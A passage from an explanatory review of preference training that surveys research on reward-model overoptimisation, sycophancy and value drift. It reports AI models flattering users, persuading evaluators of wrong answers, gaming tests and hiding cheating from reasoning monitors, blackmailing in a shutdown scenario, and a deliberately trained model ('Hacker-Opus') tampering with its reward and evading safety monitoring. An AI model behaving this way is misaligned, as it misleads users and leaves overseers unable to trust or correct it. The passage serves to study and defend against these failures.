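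The team also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier, whose accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Training on the contrast moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The stronger teacher's direction is closer to the true one, so the difference points partly towards the true direction, however poor both teachers are. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and rarely make the student's errors worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate will improve a student that is 80 per cent accurate.

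The proof shows that the student will improve, but not necessarily by much. In this example, if all the errors are exactly at right angles, one pair of teachers can raise the student from 80.0 to at most 80.2 per cent. A hundred pairs with unrelated errors would raise it to 88 per cent, because the errors would largely cancel while the useful part added up. Real models from one family tend to share errors, so their gains should fall between these two.

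Later experiments partly confirm the idea for reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs from two small reasoning models improved a student about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) examines the labels more closely. On reasoning tasks, when exactly one of the two answers was correct, it came from the larger model only about 66 per cent of the time. In most pairs both answers were wrong, so anything the student learned from them had to come from one answer being less wrong than the other.

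Training on some contrasts doesn't help the student, or makes it worse. One pair of search models in that study failed to improve a stronger student. In Geng and colleagues' tests, gains grew with the difference in quality up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training an 8-billion-parameter student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to a 32-billion-parameter model's made the student worse. Both models' answers were much better than anything the student would have written, and training made it less likely to produce either, so it may have been learning to avoid good answers.

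A student trained on contrasts can also learn the wrong difference. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models will predict the label. Suppose the larger model opens with "Certainly" 90 per cent of the time and the smaller one 10 per cent of the time. Someone who chose the answer that opened with "Certainly", and guessed when both or neither did, would pick the preferred answer 90 per cent of the time. The student may then learn to say "Certainly" rather than to reason. Developers can reduce the risk by drawing both answers from the same model, but then they need a judge to pick the better one.

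## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect judge

People, reward models and model labellers all misjudge some answers, and training makes the overrated answers more common along with the good ones. For example, a student model can learn to open with "Certainly", which raises its reward without improving its answers. Labels that are accurate enough to improve a model at first can stop helping, or start doing harm, if training on them continues for long enough.

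### Why selection favours overrated answers

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n selection, where we sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the true quality of each answer comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent error drawn from an identical curve. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the error raises its score, and the highest-scoring answer usually benefits from both.

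| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Quality of the best answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The judge's errors average zero over all answers, but half of the winner's score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

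$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the errors were four times that of quality, only a fifth of a high score would be real.

Errors like these waste effort, but they never make the result worse, because quality keeps rising with the score. Quality falls only with another kind of error, which can be too rare to matter under light optimisation but decide the outcome under heavy optimisation. For example, one answer in a thousand might cite invented sources, be only average in quality, and always get a score of 10. A sample of 100 contains such an answer 9.5 per cent of the time, and the winner's average quality is still 1.60. A sample of 1,000 contains one 63 per cent of the time, which lowers the average to 0.84. With 10,000 answers, the winner is almost always one of these answers, so it is no better than an answer picked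 at random, even though its score is the highest yet.

Gao's team thinks real reward models fail in roughly this way because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may give an absurdly long one an even higher score. The team had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

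### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold one to check whether the answers had actually improved.

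They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

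Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak in true quality.

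Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many labels gave a large improvement, but training on the same labels four times was no better than training on them once. When the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, it had less to gain because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

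### Later results

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results of DPO and similar methods well. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Smaller models, and those kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

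Gao's team could not find a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, they prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two quantities in the brackets limit the gain separately. With few labels, letting the model move further achieves nothing. With a small $K$, extra labels go to waste. The best $K$ therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels.

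To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality achieved grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40 per cent, and doubling it would take about 130 billion. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is hard to distinguish from plain $\log M$, which also grows slowly.

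When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels, quality still followed the same trend, though less closely. They have not tested the rule with human labels or by training a language model. Their experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

### Correcting a faulty reward model

Developers usually respond to over-optimisation with a stronger KL penalty. In Gao's experiments this had the same effect as stopping training early, because true quality at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. The penalty keeps a model from going past the peak in true quality but doesn't raise the peak. Finding that peak requires an independent measure, such as people rating a sample of answers at intervals, because the reward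 model's own score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall.

A strict penalty on KL divergence also limits what training can add. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty gives a KL divergence of about 13.8 on that prompt, more than picking the best of 60,000 answers. The penalty that protects a model from its judge's errors therefore also blocks the kind of change needed to extend the model's abilities, unless the judge is good enough for developers to relax the penalty.

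Fresh labels for the model's latest answers deal with the cause more directly, because retraining the reward model on them corrects mistakes such as the score of 10 for invented sources. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a run into $k$ rounds of equal distance:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

This is the same as $k$ times the gain from one round of distance $d/k$, so the formula assumes that every round is as productive as the first. The team derived it without testing it and noted that it must fail for large $k$. The formula also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it implies that new labels don't reduce the ordinary random error in the first table. The best evidence that fresh labels help still comes from Christiano's simulated robots, where collecting labels throughout training stopped agents from exploiting the learned reward.

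Averaging several reward models reduces random error, as long as their errors differ. In the example with 100 answers, the answer picked by a single judge has an average quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the best available. Averaging five judges with independent errors would raise the quality of the chosen answer to 2.29. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reach only 1.98, and an unlimited number would reach 2.05. Averaging doesn't help with the invented sources if every judge mistakes them for real ones. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share such mistakes, much as model judges share a bias toward long answers.

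A more cautious approach gives an answer a low score whenever the reward models disagree about it. This penalises strange answers, which are the most likely to be overrated, but it also penalises good but unusual ones. Aouad and colleagues cite two groups who found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation. One of them, Eisenstein and colleagues, wrote in the title of their 2023 paper that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

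Larger reward models, more labels, new rounds of feedback and groups of judges all move the point at which optimisation stops helping. None of them removes that point, because the score still differs somewhat from what the labellers would have said.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

Gao's design could not show what happens when labellers are mistaken, because the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues point to an early example from OpenAI's robotics work, in which a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even a reward model that perfectly matched the labellers' judgments would have rewarded this behaviour.

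With chatbots, the best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They then looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win comparisons. People and reward models usually chose a correct answer over a well-written sycophantic one, but chose the sycophantic one often enough to matter. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

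The risk of sycophancy is greatest on topics where most labellers prefer the sycophantic answer, perhaps because they share the user's mistake and have no time to check. If labellers favour that answer 60–40, training can lead the model to give it 98 per cent of the time, as happened with the asterisks.

Preference labels are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the released product. They found two forms of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training, including those that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Preference labels therefore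 can't be the whole explanation. Imitating example conversations in which an assistant politely accepts correction might be enough to produce it.

Most of the trained models were also poor at telling when to change an answer after a user objected. If the objection named another answer, they abandoned answers they had been confident in as often as ones they had been unsure of. Changing an answer is sensible when the model was unsure, and users presumably like it, but these models had learned to do it regardless of how likely their original answer was to be right.

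### Convincing answers and correct ones

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied a problem that is harder for an onlooker to spot than flattery. The researchers trained models to answer questions and write programs, then asked people to judge outputs that could be checked against known answers and software tests. Training against an ordinary, imperfect reward taught the models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong.

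A hypothetical example shows why training would push in this direction. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60 per cent. If the model makes its wrong answers more plausible, so that evaluators approve 60 per cent of them, the overall rate rises to 70 per cent. To gain as much by being right, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. Making wrong answers more plausible may well be easier, and it makes the evaluators' labels less useful because they separate right from wrong less sharply.

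To find out whether the reward had caused the problem, Wen's team repeated the training with a perfect one. The model earned a reward only when it answered a question correctly or wrote a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model's explanations were often unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators marked the answers "unsure". So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce misleading answers, and the model in the first experiment learned to persuade because it was rewarded for persuading.

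Automatic checks come closest to removing the limit. If a proof checker never accepts a false proof, no amount of training can teach a model to get one past it. But the checker only tests whether a proof is valid, so a model trained on proofs alone may write ones that nobody can follow, just as Wen's model gave correct answers with poor explanations. Software tests are weaker because a program can pass them by recognising the inputs and returning stored results. Heavy optimisation against a fixed set of tests can therefore go wrong in the same way as optimisation against a reward model.

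Where no such check exists, a second model can write a critique to help the person judging. A labeller may be unable to tell whether 200 lines of code are correct, but can easily confirm a critique's claim that the program crashes on an empty list. If such critiques exposed half of the wrong answers that evaluators would otherwise have approved, the approval rate for wrong answers in the example would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, and training would reward persuasion much less.

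The benefit depends on the critic being right about faults that people miss. Many of the critiques in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments were inaccurate or overstated, and a critic from the same model family as the writer may overlook the same mistakes. A critic trained on human approval could also learn to raise objections that merely sound good. So critiques are better seen as moving the limit than removing it. They help most when they point to something the labeller can check.

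### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

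The update had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI thought the new reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

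Adding a modest reward for users' approval could make a model favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs-up ratings give them 0 and 1. With a quarter of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.55, but with half the weight, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The flattering answer scores higher once the weight passes 37.5 per cent, and with a weak KL penalty the model's behaviour can shift most of the way from one answer to the other over a small range of weights.

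OpenAI's checks before release did little to catch this. Its standard tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, unsurprisingly, since it relied on much the same signal as the new reward: whether people liked the answers at the time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well. The company later called that the wrong decision.

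Collecting fresh labels would not have prevented the failure, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that contributed to it were already fresh labels from real users on the model's recent answers. New labels correct a reward model that has drifted away from its labellers' judgements. When the labellers' own reactions are a poor guide, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on immediate approval. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat poor behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes make a bad model less likely to reach the public, but they don't stop training from producing one.

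### Training pressure on written reasoning

Another remedy is to watch for cheating and penalise it, which makes the detector part of the judge. This can go wrong if training puts pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, in which that happened. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

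Over the course of training, features of the model's answers that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less.

If those features track the amount of cheating, every 100 cases at the start would have become 126 by the end. Cases the model mentioned in its reasoning, which a reader could catch, would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while unmentioned cases would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

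Some made-up rewards show how this can happen. Suppose cheating always earns 1, honest work earns 0.3 on average because it often fails, and mentioning a cheat reduces the reward by 0.5. A cheat that the model mentions then earns 0.5, which is still more than honest work. Raising the penalty above 0.7 would make open cheating earn less than honest work, but silent cheating would still earn 1.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in cheating. Cheng's quotation doesn't include a figure for cheating in the comparison run, and models can learn more shortcuts as training continues even without that pressure.

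These results are a reason not to let the judge score a model's written reasoning. Developers can then still use the reasoning to spot faults in the reward and fix them, for instance by closing a loophole in a test. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labels and uses no monitor that the model could learn to evade. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and it helped in all three. The method makes cheating easier to see but leaves the reward for cheating in place, so it has to be combined with a better judge.

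## Whether feedback changes a model's values

It is harder to find out whether feedback changes a model's values than to find faults in its behaviour, such as flattery and unreported cheating, because questions like how many immigrants a country should admit or when a lie is justified have no agreed answer. Researchers usually ask a model such questions at several points in training and record how its answers change.

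### Measuring values through stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's values as the positions behind its answers to questions that call for a judgment. Asking for the current immigration rate doesn't call for one, but asking whether to stop immigration does. An answer can support a topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and this is its stance. A model's value on a topic $T$ is the average probability of each stance:

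$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[p(s \mid x, y, T)\right]_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support},\ \text{neutral},\ \text{oppose}\}}$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic and $y$ is an answer from the model $\theta$. Suppose a model supports immigration in 30 per cent of its answers, is neutral in 60 per cent and opposes it in 10 per cent. If further training changes these shares to 50, 45 and 5 per cent, its support has drifted by 20 percentage points.

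The 550 test questions came from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. The team had GPT-4o reword the prompts as questions and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, the death penalty and work–life balance. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of 25,000 answers.

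A model's stance is what it says when asked directly, which is different from knowing a norm or acting on it under pressure. A tester could ask a model what its developer's rules say about blackmail, ask whether blackmail is wrong, and then put it in a simulated office where it could prevent its own shutdown by threatening to reveal an affair. The model might recite the rule, condemn blackmail and still make the threat. Behaviour that training has rewarded does not necessarily show what the model would do in other situations.

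### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stances early

Bhatia's team started with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They fine-tuned each on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model wrote.

People use the WildChat and Alpaca datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the political leanings of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the model's answers by 38 points, with almost all of the shift occurring in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both shifts were towards the most common stance in the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant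 WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62 per cent looked like refusals, while 38 per cent discussed the question in a balanced way. Much of the drift towards neutrality may therefore be a habit of declining to answer, which is a value only in a weak sense.

The refusals came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Feedback given to one model can influence another model trained on its answers, so a stance attributed to supervised fine-tuning in an experiment may come partly from that earlier feedback.

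### Preference pairs that differ in values

The team next trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen starting model and changes the model little once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues slightly understate the drift they found when they call it minimal. Training on UltraFeedback moved no stance on abortion by more than 13 points, but it raised support on climate change by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

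They attribute the generally small changes to the content of the training pairs. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If two answers about immigration are both neutral and the labeller picks the clearer one, the label doesn't indicate which stance on immigration to prefer.

To test this explanation, the team built 9,453 pairs that did differ in values. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers then trained one copy of each model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from WildChat. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers taking the preferred stance:

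| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | 15 | 53 |
| Immigration, oppose | 8 | 2 | 46 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | 43 | 84 |
| Abortion, oppose | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Climate action, support | 5 | 24 | 44 |
| Climate action, oppose | 4 | 2 | 57 |

Preference training can reverse or create a stance, at least on the topics it covers. Training on the standard datasets changed stances little because the two responses in a pair rarely differed in stance.

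The paper's explanation of why the methods differ is less convincing. Bhatia and colleagues say DPO amplifies stances a model already takes and moves it only partway towards ones it seldom takes. That fits the results for immigration, but on abortion and climate action the opposing stance gained more than the supporting one. Their text also gives 0.46 as the change in *support* for immigration after training on opposing answers, but their full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

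They also seem to have read $\beta$ in DPO backwards. They write that a smaller $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. But for the DPO formula to give the preferred answer a 95 per cent chance of winning, training must raise that answer's log-probability, relative to the other's, by about $2.9/\beta$. That is 29 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value they used, and 6 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further, just as a weaker KL penalty does in PPO, as they say in their own paragraph on PPO.

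DPO's larger effect may be due more to its learning rate, which controls how large each update is, than to its formula. The learning rate was twenty times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. These were recommended settings for each method, but they make it hard to separate the two causes.

PPO changed stances much more when the team started from the Llama model trained on Alpaca. Rewarding opposing answers raised opposition by 37 points on immigration and by 54 on economic and social policy. The KL penalty alone therefore can't explain why the WildChat model barely moved. Part of the reason may be that PPO learns only from answers the model writes, and the WildChat model rarely wrote one opposing immigration. Training the Alpaca model with DPO on the reverse labels lowered its share of answers opposing immigration by 13 points, so at least 13 per cent must have opposed it from the start.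 DPO didn't depend on what the model would have written, because the researchers supplied both answers.

This can't be the full explanation, because the WildChat model supported climate action in at least 40 per cent of its answers. That gave PPO many supportive answers to reinforce, yet rewarding support added only 5 points. There is no second model to check this against, because the drifts printed for the Qwen model trained on Alpaca are identical to Llama's, probably through a copying error.

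### Where Gemini's traits come from

Bhatia's models were small and were trained with far less reinforcement learning than a commercial pipeline uses. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Gemini's supervised fine-tuning but no further training, then compared the results with the released models.

Some tests posed ethical dilemmas, others counted unsafe answers and needless refusals, and one gave the model a programming problem in which it could cheat a timing script. The team also ran the fine-tuned models and the released ones on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two groups scored much alike throughout, and the researchers concluded, contrary to their expectations, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They warned against extending the result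 to other model families and said it might change in future versions of Gemini. They also noted that many of the behaviours flagged in the user data were probably false alarms.

Similar scores mean that the later stages made little net difference on these tests, but a feedback-trained model may still have written the fine-tuning examples, as GPT-3.5 did for WildChat.

A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team shows how strongly such traits pass from a teacher model to a student. To find out why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data so often fails to remove the bad behaviour, the researchers studied three of Gemini's faults: committing blackmail in a contrived scenario, denying that the year is 2026, and showing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

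Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied only which model wrote the answers. With answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model blackmailed and doubted the date. Both faults largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, and answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar result. Distress depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

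Changing the answers to a small group of prompts was enough to produce or remove each behavior. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on only those prompts produced the doubts about the date, and replacing Gemini's answers on only those prompts removed them. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest hardly changed the doubts. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts, perhaps because Gemini blackmails when it treats a scenario as a part to play.

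Deleting examples leaves the model with no guidance on those prompts, and it seems to learn the same habit from milder signs of it in the remaining data. Replacing the answers gives the model something else to learn. The team still doesn't know which features of the remaining examples teach the habit. In one run, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that had drawn a refusal, less than 1 per cent of the data, were enough to increase blackmail.

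The students blackmailed more often than the models that taught them, so they weren't simply copying. The fine-tuned Olmo model hardly ever noticed that blackmail was possible, so its good record on blackmail isn't much of a credit to its training data.

The researchers suggest that once reinforcement learning has given a teacher model a good trait, it is relatively easy to pass the trait on to later models through example answers. A test that left reinforcement learning out of a later model's training would then show no effect on the trait, even though the trait originally came from reinforcement learning.

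### Reward models bring leanings of their own

The base model also affects the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the original language model in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

One method has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. In earlier work, where the question was what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

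To see whether this was a fluke, the researchers used 54 variations of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed, as would be expected if the rankings reflect a preference. The difference is one of degree, since even the Llama reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, by 3.7 to 2.3 on average.

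The same split appeared in the base models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. The team also compared the two families' chat models by treating Llama as if feedback training had produced it from Gemma. By the formula behind DPO, the reward that would have done this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Unweighted, that score is dominated by junk that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

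$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 per cent of the time and Llama 60 per cent, the score is 0.63. A string of symbols with probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a million scores only 0.000005, although the ratio between its probabilities is far bigger. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the difference generally grew with model size.

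Preference data can reduce this difference, but it takes a lot. The researchers trained pairs of reward models, one from each family, on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training. Overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000, and another group's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group's training method preserves the original model's ability to write, and may have preserved its leanings too.

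A leaning in the base model can therefore affect the result twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. Suppose a model mentions freedom rather than love 60 per cent of the time, and a reward model from the same family scores freedom 0.2 higher than love. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, so the trained model mentions freedom 92 per cent of the time. This can happen even if no labeller preferred freedom. Some of the reward may come from the base model's training text, however carefully a developer chooses whose preferences to pool.

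One-word answers are a narrow test, though. Christian and colleagues cite earlier results showing similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but they didn't train chatbots with these reward models to see whether advice about, say, leaving a marriage would change. Their results, which cover only the reward models, fit Young's hypothesis that pretraining creates directions for values that later training uses.

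### When learning to cheat spreads

Anthropic published evidence in November 2025 that reinforcement learning can change a model's character, though the experiments so far might suggest that it has little effect. A model learned to get rewards on coding tasks by cheating, and then also misbehaved in situations where nobody had rewarded misbehaviour.

The company has since studied the effect on a larger scale. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes how it trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from real training runs, all known to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

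Hacker-Opus still behaved well in tests with no clear grader, so the researchers describe it as seeking reward within the task at hand, which is narrower than becoming malicious in general. This behaviour is also easy to miss, because a developer who questioned Hacker-Opus about ethics, or watched it in settings with no apparent grader, might have found little wrong.

This is consistent with the Gemini results, because Google DeepMind measured how the later stages of its own training pipeline had changed its models, while Anthropic deliberately chose rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior well beyond the training tasks, and how much it does so depends on which behavior is rewarded.

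The effect of feedback on a model's values also depends on the training prompt. In Anthropic's 2025 study, misbehaviour spread much less when the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, even though the model still learned to cheat and received the same reward for it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* to examine why a change of prompt might do this. In a toy experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the training examples included an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish, and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

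Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start giving hostile answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a further experiment, adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, and removing it after training, prevented most of the hostility, though the models still wrote insecure code. The same line worked for examples of reward cheating. More surprisingly, it worked for examples in which the assistant professed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on those examples without the line had also made models hostile.

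Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so reducing the loss requires less general change to the model. If the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6, and training has to change the model a good deal to reduce it. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11 and little needs to change. As this account predicts, an instruction that described the model as a writer of code but didn't mention any faults gave no protection.

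The protection is incomplete, since some prompts could still bring out hostile answers after training, including one that only said the model writes insecure code. Anthropic tested the method at the same time and found that it was hard to predict which instructions would work and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Its researchers also cite work by Azarbal and colleagues that reduced reward cheating by using such prompts during reinforcement learning. In that setting the model produces the bad behaviour itself, so a prompt that invites cheating could also make cheating more common.

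### Training on reasons

If the same action can teach a model different things in different contexts, developers might do better to also train it on the reasons for the action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in simulations. In one simulation, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair.

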